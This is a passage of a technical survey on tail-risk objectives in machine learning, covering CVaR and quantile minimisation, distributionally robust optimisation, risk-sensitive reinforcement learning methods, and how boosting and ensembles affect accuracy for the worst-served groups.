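Meng and Gower found that the basic algorithm can diverge if the step size is badly chosen. One reason is that η has the same units as the loss but the model's parameters do not, so no single step size suits both when the scale of the loss changes. Their method gives η and the parameters separate step sizes, scaled by the initial loss. It also makes a smaller update when the loss is only slightly above η, since a full step could push the loss far below η for no benefit. Research on the problem continues, as in *Exponential Adaptive Smoothing and Importance Sampling for Optimization of the Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026). Importance sampling generally means drawing informative examples more often and correcting their weights.

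### Why a quantile is harder to minimise

If the loss is a convex function of the model's parameters, Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula is convex in the parameters and η together, so any local minimum is a global minimum. Neural networks don't satisfy this condition, but a quantile can have local minima that aren't global even in very simple problems.

Suppose a model must make a single forecast for four equally likely outcomes, 0, 2, 10 and 11, and the loss is the absolute error. The 50% quantile of the loss is the second-smallest error. A forecast of 1 gives a quantile of 1, and any small change to the forecast raises it. A forecast of 10.5 gives a quantile of 0.5, but a method that moves there from 1 in small steps would have to pass through 5, where the quantile is 5.

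| Forecast | 50% quantile of the loss | CVaR, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5.5 |
| 10.5 | 0.5 | 9.5 |

CVaR has no misleading local minimum here, and every forecast between 5 and 6.5 minimises it.

On a finite dataset, a quantile usually equals the loss of a single case. Its gradient then comes from that case alone and can change abruptly when another case takes its place. Rockafellar and Uryasev recommend minimising CVaR, which is never below the quantile, so a low CVaR guarantees a low quantile. But minimising CVaR doesn't always give the lowest possible quantile, as the forecast of 5 shows.

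*Conditional value-at-risk under reward-penalty mechanism with applications to robust portfolio management* (2026) notes that the worst-case quantile and the worst-case CVaR are equal when a developer knows only the mean and variance of the loss and prepares for the worst distribution with that mean and variance.

### Outliers and wrong labels

A correct model often has a high loss on a mislabelled example. If 1% of training labels are wrong and these examples have the highest losses, they get 1% of the weight under ERM but make up 20% of the tail at α = 0.05.

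Zhai and colleagues tested this on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether criminal defendants will reoffend. CVaR and chi-squared training gave lower and much less stable accuracy than ERM, both on average and for the worst-served demographic group. They then ran five rounds of training a model with ERM and removing the 200 training examples with the highest losses, which left 4,049 of the 5,049 examples. Both tail methods became stable and accurate on this smaller set. When they flipped 20% of its labels at random, the instability returned, while ERM got only slightly worse.

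The label-flipping experiment is stronger evidence because the researchers knew which error they had introduced. Removing the highest-loss examples may also have removed correctly labelled people whose cases were unusual.

The proposed remedy, DORO, discards the share ε of each batch with the highest losses and applies the tail objective to the rest. With ε = 0.25, it drops the 3 from the losses 0, 0, 1 and 3, and the CVaR at α = 0.5 falls from 2 to 0.67. If the 3 came from a wrong label, the model no longer learns from the error. But a real patient with a rare disease can have the same loss, and DORO would then discard a case that the tail objective was meant to protect.

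DORO's guarantee for the worst group is also weak at realistic settings. Zhai and colleagues proved that, for non-negative losses, the worst-group loss is at most the larger of three times the DORO version of CVaR and 3σ√(ε/(1 − ε))/α, where σ is an upper bound on the root-mean-square loss. With α = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the second quantity is 3.02σ. Under any training method, a group containing at least a tenth of the cases has an average loss of at most σ/√0.1, or 3.16σ, so the guarantee barely improves on that.

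*Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) uses the same kind of filter and calls it an "optimistic" layer. The name fits because the method assumes the best about which data are clean, though it still assumes the worst about how the population might change.

Li and colleagues argue for treating these two problems separately, since wrong data enter before training and a changed population appears afterwards. They also warn that CVaR and many related sets can amplify outliers, so they use a Wasserstein ball instead. Their algorithm estimates the averages it needs with methods that tolerate corrupted data. If an adversary replaces a share ε of the training data, the error in the objective is at most proportional to √ε. The proof covers only linear models with suitable convex losses. Small Wasserstein balls also don't allow distant groups to become much more common, so a developer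 worried about rare groups would lose most of the protection that CVaR provides.

### Choosing the size of the set

The right radius depends on what it should protect against. If the only concern is that the training sample is small, the radius can shrink towards zero as data accumulate, and DRO becomes ordinary ERM. If the concern is that the population will change, more data from the old population don't justify a smaller radius.

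To account for sampling error, the usual method makes the set of distributions large enough to contain the true one with high probability. *Ordered Risk Minimization* (Coppens and Patrinos, 2023) explains that this is often too cautious. It instead uses the smallest radius for the set at which the worst-case average exceeds the true expected loss with a chosen probability, even if the true distribution lies outside the set. The radius depends only on the sample size, that probability and the type of set, so a developer can look it up in a table. The method requires a known upper limit on the loss. Its guarantee is for a model fixed in advance, and is weaker if a developer picks the best of many models on the same data.

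A developer can set α to the population share of the smallest group they want to protect. A chi-squared ball of radius (1/α − 1)/2, or 4.5 for a group with a 10% share, is large enough to include a distribution made up entirely of that group. Zhai and colleagues use (1/α − 1)²/2 in their theory, which gives a radius of 40.5 for the same group and a much more pessimistic objective.

Setting α to the smallest group's share of the data may not work best in practice. The smallest group in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, contains about 0.8% of the images, but Zhai and colleagues got the best worst-group accuracy from CVaR training at α = 0.1. Wrong labels may explain part of this gap. The researchers guess that about 0.5% of the data are noise. If these examples had the highest losses, they would make up more than 60% of the tail at α = 0.008 but only 5% at α = 0.1.

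Zhai and colleagues could identify the best α because they knew the groups in their validation data. They also tried choosing models by CVaR and other measures that don't need group labels, but none worked well. A method that trains without group labels may therefore still need them for tuning. Validation accuracy can't replace the labels because, as explained earlier, tail objectives on the zero-one loss can't favour a classifier with a higher error rate.

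### The price in average performance

Training a model on its worst cases puts less weight on the others. On CelebA, for example, CVaR training raised worst-group accuracy from 54% to 66% but lowered average accuracy from 95% to 83%.

One remedy is to minimise a weighted average of the mean and CVaR. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) shows that this blend equals the worst-case expected loss when each case's weight has a minimum as well as a maximum. For the losses 0, 0, 1 and 3, an equal blend of the mean and the CVaR at α = 0.5 lets each case's weight range from 0.5 to 1.5 times its original 0.25. The worst weights are 0.125, 0.125, 0.375 and 0.375, which give a loss of 1.5. Because every case keeps some weight, the model still learns from ordinary cases.

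With a very flexible model, by contrast, the tail objective may change almost nothing. If a network fits every training example nearly perfectly, all its training losses are close to zero, and so is their average under any weights. *Contextures* (2025) warns that DRO may then do no better than ERM, because both lead to very similar models. It recommends strong regularisation, stopping training early or using a different loss function. The first two keep the network from fitting every example, so some training losses stay high enough for the weights to matter, but they can also lower its average accuracy.

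## Tail objectives in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent takes a sequence of actions and tries to collect as much reward as possible. The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability of moving to each next state, and the reward for each move. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a trajectory is one run of a policy from start to finish. The return is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory. Many models multiply each reward by a discount factor γ for every step of delay, so that early rewards count for more. In this setting, CVaR is the average return over the worst share α of trajectories, so the agent tries to maximise it.

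### Why past rewards matter

Suppose an agent first gets a reward of 0 or 10 with equal probability. In both cases it moves to the same state, where it chooses between a safe action that gives a reward of 4 and a gamble that gives 0 or 12 with equal probability.

Dynamic programming finds the policy with the highest expected return by working backwards from the last step. If an agent must choose between a gamble that pays 6 on average and a safe action that pays 4, it should gamble. It can ignore the reward it has already collected, because that reward adds the same amount to the expected return of both actions. An agent maximizing CVaR can't ignore it, because the best action may depend on how much the agent has already collected.

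| Action after 0 | Action after 10 | Mean return | CVaR, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 9 | 4 |
| Safe | Gamble | 10 | 4 |
| Gamble | Safe | 10 | 6 |
| Gamble | Gamble | 11 | 5 |

The policy with the highest CVaR takes the gamble after a reward of 0 and the safe action after a reward of 10. After a 0, the return falls in the worst half whether the gamble wins or loses, so only the gamble's average matters. After a 10, the safe action gives a return of 14, which is outside the worst half, while losing the gamble would give 10. A policy that depends only on the current state acts the same way in both cases, and its CVaR is at most 5.

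*On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) states that the principle behind dynamic programming fails for CVaR in sequential decisions, and that the best policy may depend on the whole history of the trajectory.

### Static and nested risk

Static risk applies the risk measure once, to the total return, as in the table. Nested risk applies it at every step, working backwards from the last. At the last step of the example, the gamble has a CVaR of 0 at α = 0.5 and the safe action has a CVaR of 4, so maximizing nested CVaR means taking the safe action after either reward. That policy has a static CVaR of 4 instead of 6.

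Nested risk is compatible with dynamic programming, and an agent optimizing it never has a reason to abandon its plan, whereas an agent optimizing static risk may. The best static plan is to gamble after a 0, but an agent that recalculated CVaR for the remaining reward at that point would play safe. The agent reaches a CVaR of 6 only if it keeps to the original plan.

Nested risk has the drawback that its pessimism accumulates with each step. Suppose a trajectory has 100 independent rewards, each normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The return has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, so its static CVaR at α = 0.05 is about 79. Nested CVaR instead adds up the CVaRs of the individual steps, each −1.06, to get −106, and returns that low practically never occur. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator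 on L-infinity*, warn that nested risk is harder to interpret and often makes agents too cautious. Static risk is better when the developer cares about the total, such as an investor's final wealth.

### Worst-case transition models

A robust MDP protects against errors in the transition probabilities. The developer specifies a set of possible transition models and looks for the policy with the highest expected return under the worst of them.

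For some uncertainty sets, solving a robust MDP is the same as maximising CVaR. In the dual form of CVaR, an imagined adversary can multiply the probability of any outcome by up to 1/α, which is 2 at α = 0.5. If the adversary can use the full factor again at every step, the robust MDP is equivalent to nested CVaR. If the agent always gambles, the adversary doubles the probability of a first reward of 0 from 50% to 100%, then does the same to the probability of losing the gamble. The expected return is therefore 0, although this trajectory originally had a probability of only 25%.

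If the factor of 2 instead applies to the whole trajectory, the adversary can raise that probability only to 50%, and the worst expected return is 5, which is the policy's static CVaR. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) describes 1/α as a "perturbation budget". Static CVaR has one budget for the whole trajectory, while nested CVaR renews it at every step.

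The same reasoning applies to other uncertainty sets. If the adversary can choose a new transition model from a Kullback-Leibler ball at every step, the robust MDP is equivalent to applying the corresponding risk measure at every step. But some errors are constant, such as when a robot's wheels may have less grip throughout a journey than its developer assumed. An adversary limited to such errors must choose one transition model and keep it. The worst expected return is then generally neither the static nor the nested CVaR.

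### The CVaR decomposition and its refutation

Yinlam Chow and co-authors tried to combine static CVaR with dynamic programming in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015). Their method tracks how much of the adversary's budget remains. At α = 0.05, the adversary can multiply the probability of a trajectory by up to 20. If it doubles the probability of the next state, a factor of 10 is left for later steps, which corresponds to α = 0.1. The method therefore adds the current risk level to the agent's state.

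In general, if the adversary changes the probability of the next state s from pₛ to ζₛ, the risk level there becomes αζₛ/pₛ. With rewards counted from the next state onwards,

CVaR at level α = min over ζ of Σ ζₛ × (CVaR from state s at level αζₛ/pₛ).

Chow and co-authors also used this equation to choose actions, taking the action with the highest value at each state and risk level. Risk levels lie between 0 and 1, so they are easy to divide into a grid. A single calculation also seemed to give the best policy for every starting risk level. Other researchers built on the method, for example to plan the motion of automated vehicles.

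The method can give the wrong answer. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) proved this with a small counterexample in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*. In the counterexample, the process starts in state s₁ or s₂ with equal probability, and the agent takes one action.

| State | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| s₁ | a₁ | −50 with probability 40%, 100 with probability 60% |
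| s₁ | a₂ | 0 |
| s₂ | a₁ | 10 |

If the agent takes a₂ in s₁, the reward is 0 or 10 with equal probability, so the CVaR at α = 0.5 is 0. If it takes a₁ there, the worst half consists of the 20% of trajectories that return −50 and another 30% that return 10, which gives a CVaR of −14. The highest CVaR is therefore 0, but the decomposition gives 4.

| Adversary's probability of s₁ | Value of a₁ in s₁ | Value of a₂ in s₁ | Higher value |
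|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −14 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The error comes from the order of the choices. A real agent has one policy, and CVaR evaluates it under the probabilities that are worst for that policy, which are 0.4 for a₁ and 1 for a₂. The decomposition instead lets the agent choose its action after the adversary has chosen the probabilities. The adversary then does best with 0.6, which gives a value of 4 that no policy can achieve. The two actions also tie at 0.6, so the algorithm may return a₁, whose true CVaR is −14, and a finer grid of risk levels doesn't correct the error.

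Hau and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers missed the error because the equation is correct for evaluating a fixed policy. They say comments from Chow inspired their paper.

They also proved that a similar decomposition does work for a quantile. To maximise the 5% quantile of the return, the agent can divide the 5% probability of a worse result among the next states. With two equally likely states, it could allow a 2% chance of a worse result in one and 8% in the other. It then maximises the quantile at the allowed level in each state, and the lower of the two results is the overall quantile. The agent chooses both the division and the actions to raise the quantile, so the order of these choices doesn't matter.

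### One policy for several risk levels

Godbout and Durand explained why the computed value can be too high. Their example is a version of Hau and colleagues' process with three actions in s₁ and different numbers from those above. Under the policy that Chow's method returns, the agent takes a₁ in s₁ if the risk level there is above 0.5, and a₂ otherwise. Starting from α = 0.5, the method calculates a risk level of 0.5 in s₁, so the agent takes a₂.

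The worst half of this policy's trajectories are exactly those that pass through s₁. To count only those, the adversary would have to double the probability of s₁, which raises the risk level there to 1. But at that level the policy takes a₁, so the calculation leaves out the worst case for a₂. Godbout and Durand proved that the computed value is never below the policy's true CVaR, and that the two are equal if the policy ignores the risk level.

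They also proved that there may be no single policy that is optimal for every starting risk level. In their version of the process, a₂ is the best action in s₁ for a starting α below 0.375, a₃ is best between 0.375 and 0.6875, and a₁ is best above that. An agent following the best policy for α = 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 has a risk level of 0.5 when it reaches s₁. To be optimal for all three starting values, a single policy would have to take three different actions at the same state and risk level.

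Godbout and Durand recommend training a separate policy for each risk level of interest. Their proof covers deterministic policies that depend on the state and risk level, so it doesn't rule out a shared calculation that tracks the accumulated reward instead.

### Adding a threshold to the state

Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott had published a method that tracks accumulated reward in 2011, and the counterexample doesn't affect it. It uses Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, which for a return R becomes

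CVaR = max over η of η − E[(η − R)₊]/α.

The method has four steps:

1. Choose a threshold η for the total return.
2. Add to the state the amount of reward the agent still needs to reach η.
3. Use ordinary dynamic programming to minimise the expected shortfall below η at the end of the trajectory.
4. Repeat for other thresholds and keep the policy with the highest value of the formula.

The table applies these steps to the first example in this section, with α = 0.5.

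| η | Action after 0 | Action after 10 | Average shortfall | η − shortfall/0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Safe | Either | 0 | 4 |
| 12 | Gamble | Safe | 3 | 6 |
| 20 | Gamble | Gamble | 9.5 | 1 |

With η = 12, an agent that got a 0 needs 12 more to reach the threshold. It falls short by 8 if it takes the safe action and by 6 on average if it gambles. An agent that got a 10 needs only 2 more, which the safe action guarantees. The method thus finds the policy with a CVaR of 6. It can choose the threshold and the policy in either order because it maximises over both.

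The extra variable makes the method computationally demanding because it can take any value, which turns even an MDP with a few states into one with infinitely many. The agent also gets no feedback until it learns the shortfall at the end of the trajectory, which makes it hard to tell which actions were responsible.

### Redistributing the reward

Muni and colleagues solved the feedback problem by rewarding the agent at every step for the change in its shortfall. Let z be the reward collected so far minus the threshold, so that a negative z is a shortfall. After a reward r, the redistributed reward is

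min(0, z + r) − min(0, z),

and z becomes (z + r)/γ. Dividing by γ expresses z in terms of the next step's rewards, which the discount factor makes less valuable. In one of their examples the threshold is 0 and γ = 0.5.

| Step | Original reward | z before the step | Redistributed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −3 | 2 | −1 |
| 3 | +1 | −2 | +1 |

The discounted sum of the redistributed rewards is 0 − 0.5 + 0.25 = −0.25. The discounted return is 1 − 1.5 + 0.25, also −0.25, so the new rewards add up to the correct shortfall. Bäuerle and Ott's method would give a reward of 0 at every step before the end. If the process never ends, a value of zero for every state satisfies their equation, so an algorithm can settle on values that don't show which action is better. Muni and colleagues proved that their own equation has only one bounded solution, the correct one.

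In practice, z is rounded to a grid. With grid spacing Δ, the error in the computed CVaR is at most γΔ/((1 − γ)α). At γ = 0.95 and α = 0.05 this is 380Δ, so a small tail may require a very fine grid. Because z changes predictably once the agent has observed a reward, a single observed move can update the estimates for every value of z, so learning takes less data than the size of the grid suggests.

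They tested the method on a simulated robot that loses 1 for each step and 10 for entering a crater. The grid had 5,000 values of z, and they ran each policy 10,000 times. As α fell from 1 to 0.01, the robot entered fewer craters and the lower tail of its returns shrank. At small α, its policy had a higher CVaR than the policy that maximised the mean. An algorithm that learned from experience closely matched one that knew the transition probabilities, except at α between about 0.5 and 0.6, where the robot switched to a longer, safer route.

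In this test, one calculation gave a policy for every risk level. This doesn't contradict Godbout and Durand's proof, because each α has its own best starting threshold, so agents with different risk levels can reach the same state with different values of z. The experiment used a small map and a table of values, so it doesn't show how well the method works with neural networks.

### CVaR policy gradients

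Policy gradient methods learn from sampled trajectories and don't need a table of states. To maximise the mean, they make actions more likely when high returns follow them. A standard method for CVaR works as follows:

1. Run the current policy N times and record the returns.
2. Find the return that cuts off the worst share α, which is the value at risk (VaR).
3. Discard every trajectory with a return above it.
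4. Make the actions in each remaining trajectory less likely, in proportion to how far its return is below the VaR.

At α = 0.05, the method learns from only 50 trajectories in a batch of 1,000. Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025), in *Return Capping*, identify this waste as the method's main weakness. They illustrate risk-averse learning with a betting game in which the agent starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each with an 80% chance of winning the amount staked.

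| Share of tokens bet each time | Mean final tokens | CVaR, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 16 |
| A quarter | 37 | 17 |
| All | 268 | 0 |

Betting everything gives the highest mean, but the agent loses all its tokens in 74% of games. The worst fifth of games all end with zero, so none of them is below the VaR, the gradient is zero and the agent learns nothing. If it tries a smaller bet and finishes with 30 tokens, the method discards that game because it is outside the worst fifth. Researchers call this "blindness to success".

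As a remedy, Greenberg and colleagues proposed in 2022 to maximise the mean first and then gradually lower α. Mead and colleagues object that the agent can get stuck at the policy with the highest mean when the two objectives require very different behaviour. In the betting game, it would start from the policy of betting everything, where the gradient is zero. Another approach, published in 2024, mixes a policy trained on the mean with a risk-averse one. It helps most when the same actions are best for both objectives in much of the environment.

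### Return capping

Mead and colleagues keep every trajectory but replace any return above a cap C with C, then maximise the mean of the capped returns. They prove that this gives a policy with the highest CVaR if C equals the VaR of such a policy. The mean capped return of any policy is at most α times its CVaR plus (1 − α)C. A policy with the highest CVaR attains this bound when C equals its VaR, so any policy with a lower CVaR has a lower mean capped return.

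Capping returns is closely related to the threshold method. Since min(R, C) = C − (C − R)₊, maximising the average capped return is the same as minimising the expected shortfall below C. In the first example, with a cap of 12, the best policy has an average capped return of 9, compared with 8.5 for always gambling and 8 for always playing safe. With a cap of 4, the agent would play safe after a 0, and with a cap of 22, it would always gamble.

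The developer doesn't know the right cap in advance, so the algorithm moves the cap C a little towards the current policy's VaR after each update. It also sets a minimum cap, which keeps the gradient from vanishing when the current policy is very bad. The CVaR of any known policy is a safe minimum, because it can't exceed the best possible CVaR, which can't exceed the right cap. In the betting game, never betting gives a minimum of 16. Mead and colleagues set the minimum slightly higher than such a baseline, which usually helps but no longer guarantees that the minimum won't exceed the right cap.

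They tested return capping on the betting game, a car navigation task and mazes in which the shortest path crosses a guarded zone with a random penalty. They report that, given equal amounts of experience, it consistently did better than the existing methods and a stronger CVaR policy gradient method they built. But they chose tasks in which maximising the mean and maximising CVaR lead to very different behaviour, so the results don't show how much return capping would help when the two lead to similar behaviour.

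### Quantile policy optimisation

Jiang, Hu and Peng (2022), in *Quantile-Based Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning*, maximise a low quantile of the return instead of CVaR. Their algorithm keeps a running estimate q of the quantile and repeats three steps:

1. Run the policy once and compare its return with q.
2. If the return is above q, raise q by αβ, where β is a step size. Otherwise, lower q by (1 − α)β.
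3. If the return was at or below q, make the actions in that trajectory less likely.

These changes keep q close to the α quantile, as in Meng and Gower's algorithm. The policy changes more slowly than q, so that q can track the moving quantile. Unlike the CVaR gradient, the basic update treats every return below q the same way, whether it is slightly below or catastrophic, so it gives the agent no incentive to make its worst failures less severe.

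Jiang and colleagues first tested the algorithm on an artificial task in which the mean return is zero whatever the agent does. The 10% quantile stayed low under methods that maximise the mean, which had nothing to learn, but rose substantially under the quantile methods. In a simulated market with eight stocks and 200 trading steps, the quantile methods had a much better 30% quantile than a basic method that maximises the mean. They kept an advantage on real Dow Jones stock prices. These comparisons used only five training runs per method.

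The proof that the algorithm finds the best policy requires the quantile to have a single peak as the policy's parameters vary. Even a model with one parameter can violate this condition, as in the earlier forecasting example.

### Distributional reinforcement learning

Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the whole distribution of returns for each action, instead of only the mean. One common version trains a neural network to output several quantiles, such as the 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% points. After each move, the algorithm adds the observed reward to the discounted quantiles predicted for the next state. It then adjusts the old predictions towards these targets with a smoothed version of the pinball loss.

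*Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control via Risk-Sensitive Action-Value Iteration and Quantile Regression* (Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty based on the CVaR of safety-violation costs to this training loss. In simulations, a mobile robot trained this way reached its goal more often and collided less often than one trained without regard to risk. The objective combines the mean cost of the task with the CVaR of violations, so the experiment doesn't test whether the method maximises the CVaR of the total return.

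A simpler method uses the learned distributions to pick the action with the highest CVaR at each step. According to Muni and colleagues, Lim and Malik showed in 2022 that such methods can learn a policy that is optimal for neither static nor nested risk. The first example shows how they can miss the static optimum by ignoring the reward already collected. Even with perfect estimates of the remaining reward, the agent would calculate a CVaR of 4 for the safe action and 0 for the gamble, so it would play safe after a 0.

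Adding that reward to the state can correct the problem, and researchers have proposed distributional methods that do so, but this may not be enough in practice. Lim and Malik also proposed a correction for static CVaR, but Mead and colleagues cite later experiments in which it performed poorly compared with policy gradients.

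## Experiments with classifiers: tail training, ensembles and the worst-served groups

A developer who wants a classifier to do better on the cases it serves worst can train it on a tail objective or average several classifiers. In the CelebA experiment described earlier, training on CVaR, a tail objective, helped the worst-served group but lowered average accuracy.

### Randomised classifiers

As explained earlier, no deterministic classifier can have a lower CVaR of the zero-one loss than the one with the lowest error rate. In *Boosted CVaR Classification*, Zhai and colleagues avoid this limit with a randomised classifier, which stores several models and picks one at random for each case. If the models that get a case wrong have a combined 20% chance of being picked, the expected loss on that case is 0.2, whereas a single model's loss would be 0 or 1.

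In one example, five models are each 90% accurate, and no two are wrong on the same case. Exactly one model is therefore wrong on half of the cases, and all five are right on the other half.

| Measure | One model | Random choice of the five | Majority vote of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| CVaR, α = 0.10 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |

Zhai and colleagues prove that a randomised classifier never has a higher CVaR than a deterministic one with the same mean loss e. The randomised classifier's expected loss on any case is at most 1, and the worst fraction α of cases can't account for more than its total expected loss, so its CVaR is at most min{1, e/α}, which is exactly the deterministic classifier's CVaR.

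In the example, a majority vote makes no errors, because four correct models always outvote the fifth. A randomly chosen model does better than the vote only on cases that most of the models get wrong. If 40% of the models are right on such a case, a random pick is right 40% of the time, while the vote is always wrong.

Randomising doesn't reduce the number of errors either. One answer in ten is still wrong, so the CVaR of the losses that actually occur is still 1. Randomising only spreads the risk, so that half of people have a 20% chance of a wrong answer, instead of a tenth of people being certain to get one. This may be fairer, but it doesn't help an insurer that pays for each error.

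Zhai and colleagues also warn that people can exploit a randomised classifier by using it repeatedly. Suppose one of the five models would wrongly approve someone's credit card application. If a model is picked at random each time, that person has a 67% chance of approval within five attempts.

### Boosting for the tail

Random choice helps most if the models make different mistakes. Zhai and colleagues obtain such models by boosting:

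1. Give every training case the same weight and train a model.
2. Multiply a case's weight by about 2.7 for each model so far that got it wrong, then rescale the weights to sum to 1.
3. Train the next model on the weighted data, and repeat until there are 50 or 100 models.
4. On validation data, use linear programming to find the probability of picking each model that minimises CVaR at the chosen α.

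A developer who changes α has to repeat only the last step.

The theory assumes that, however the cases are weighted, training can find a model with a weighted error rate of at most g. In the five-model example, g is 0.2 because the errors don't overlap, so at least one model errs on no more than a fifth of the total weight. Zhai and colleagues prove that choosing uniformly at random among enough boosted models gives a CVaR on the training data of at most g plus a small margin. With 50,000 training cases and a margin of 0.1, the theory requires at least 500 models. In practice, CVaR fell only slowly after about 30 models, and training that many took three to six times as long as training one ERM model.

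The boosted classifier was tested on COMPAS, CelebA and the small-photograph datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with five repetitions each. On all four datasets, it had a much lower test CVaR than a single ERM network at small α and about the same CVaR at large α. At large α, the linear program gave almost all the probability to the first model, which was close to ordinary ERM. Improving the tail reduced accuracy on the majority group.

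Some of this improvement would probably have occurred without boosting. The proof above shows that a random choice among ordinary ERM networks with equal accuracy also has a CVaR no higher than a single network's. The experiments include neither this random choice nor a majority vote, so they don't show how much boosting adds.

Boosting also needs models that make mistakes on the training data. If every network fitted every training example, no example would gain weight, and the networks would differ only by chance.

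### Group DRO and regularisation

The same difficulty affected early experiments with Group DRO. A standard test is Waterbirds, a set of images of waterbirds and landbirds on water or land backgrounds. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) explains that models rely too much on the background because most waterbirds appear on water. The two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups, and a model that uses the background can do well on average while failing on waterbirds on land.

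Shiori Sagawa and co-authors tested Group DRO on large neural networks in 2019. According to the summary in *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), networks with zero training error still failed on the worst group in new data. Group DRO did well on that group when strong regularisation kept the training losses from falling to zero.

Changing the weights of the training examples sometimes has no effect on the final model. Suppose a linear model learns from two photographs of waterbirds, one with the bird on water and one with the bird on land. The model must output 1 for a waterbird, and it classifies any output below 0 as a landbird.

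| Photograph | Bird's shape | Background | A log seen in one photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, on water | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Training, on land | 1 | −2 | 3 |
| New, on land | 1 | −2 | 0 |

The model has three parameters and only two examples, so it can fit both exactly. If gradient descent on squared error starts from zero, every step adds multiples of the two training inputs to the parameters. Only one combination of those inputs fits both examples, and training approaches that combination whatever positive weights the examples have. The resulting parameters are about 0.41, 0.30 and 0.39. The model has learned to classify the land photograph partly by its log, and it gives the new photograph −0.18, which is wrong.

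Weights matter again if a penalty prevents an exact fit. One such penalty is half the sum of the squared parameters, added to the weighted loss. With equal weights, the output for the new photograph is then −0.11, which is still wrong. With 90% of the weight on the land photograph, the output is 0.09, which is right, and the model still classifies both training photographs correctly.

This example shows how a method can target the right group and still produce the same model as ERM, as *Contextures* warns. It doesn't prove that reweighting is useless for neural networks, because they aren't linear.

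*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) similarly reports, in its review of earlier work, that group DRO improves the worst group's accuracy on new data compared with ERM when the group labels are correct. It adds that a low training loss for a minority doesn't guarantee high test accuracy, and that a classifier trained with group DRO can be as biased as one trained with ERM.

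The labels may also define the wrong groups. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* describes a 2021 variant, Group Conditional DRO, that partly protects a minority hidden within a group by adjusting the weights of the group's examples as well as the weights of the groups.

### Ensembles and the worst classes

Averaging networks' predictions doesn't require group labels, and in some experiments it helped the worst-served cases most. In *FAIR-Ensemble*, Ko, D'souza and colleagues (2023) averaged the predictions of 20 networks with the same design, settings and training data. The networks differed only in their random starting weights, the order of the data and the random alterations to the training images. The researchers measured how the ensemble did on the ten classes where a single network was most accurate and on the ten where it was least accurate.

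| Accuracy, % | Best ten, single | Best ten, ensemble | Worst ten, single | Worst ten, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 | 92.4 | 93.5 | 50.7 | 58.3 |
| VGG16 on CIFAR-100 | 91.5 | 92.9 | 44.4 | 57.3 |
| ResNet-9 on TinyImageNet | 82.8 | 86.7 | 15.2 | 23.6 |

Across all 12 combinations of network and dataset, accuracy rose by an average of 8.4 percentage points on the worst classes and 2.0 on the best. Overall accuracy levelled off at four or five networks, but accuracy on the worst classes was still rising with 20 networks.

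The comparison depends on whether gains are measured in accuracy points or as a share of errors removed, though, because a class with 92% accuracy can gain at most eight points. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, the ensemble removed about 15% of the errors in both sets of classes. For ResNet-9 on TinyImageNet, it removed 22% of the errors in the best classes and only 10% in the worst.

Chance may also have exaggerated the gain. A single network does badly on some classes partly through bad luck in training, and its ten worst classes are likely to include these. Another network would then tend to do better on those ten even if it were no better overall.

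Ko and colleagues also trained 20 networks to recognise blond hair in CelebA, where only about 6% of the blond people are men. Combining the networks in an ensemble raised average accuracy from 92.0% to 94.0% and accuracy on blond men from 9.4% to 21.8%.

A majority vote of networks with an average accuracy of 9.4% couldn't have produced this gain. The vote is right on a photograph only if at least half the networks are, so its accuracy can't exceed 18.9%. Either the single network used for comparison was worse than the typical member, or networks that were right with high confidence outweighed a larger number that were wrong with low confidence. The second explanation is possible because the ensemble averages probabilities instead of counting votes.

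Ko and colleagues attribute the larger gains to disagreement between the networks. Averaging can't change an answer on which all the networks agree, and pairs of networks disagreed much more often on the worst classes. The relative gain in accuracy on those classes was also greater for corrupted images, at 20% for the lowest level of corruption and 40% for the highest.

### Ensembles and protected groups

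An ensemble can raise accuracy for every group and still widen the gap between groups. In *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles*, Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) trained 1,000 networks to predict age, gender or race from photographs of faces, or to identify chest X-rays with no abnormal finding. They tested ensembles of ten networks on 15 tasks and compared groups defined by age, gender or race.

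Two of their measures are the gaps between groups in positive rate and in true positive rate. For a network that predicts whether someone is at least 40, the positive rate is the share of a group that it classifies as 40 or over. The true positive rate is the share of the group's members aged 40 or over that it classifies correctly. If one group has a larger share of people aged 40 or over, even a perfect classifier has a gap in positive rates, but no gap in true positive rates.

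The table gives changes in percentage points when an ensemble replaces a single network.

| Prediction and groups compared | Accuracy | Gap in positive rates | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, men and women | +2.2 | +2.2 | +1.7 |
| Age, white and non-white people | +2.2 | +0.9 | +1.2 |
| Gender, younger and older people | +1.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| Race, younger and older people | +1.5 | −0.4 | +0.5 |

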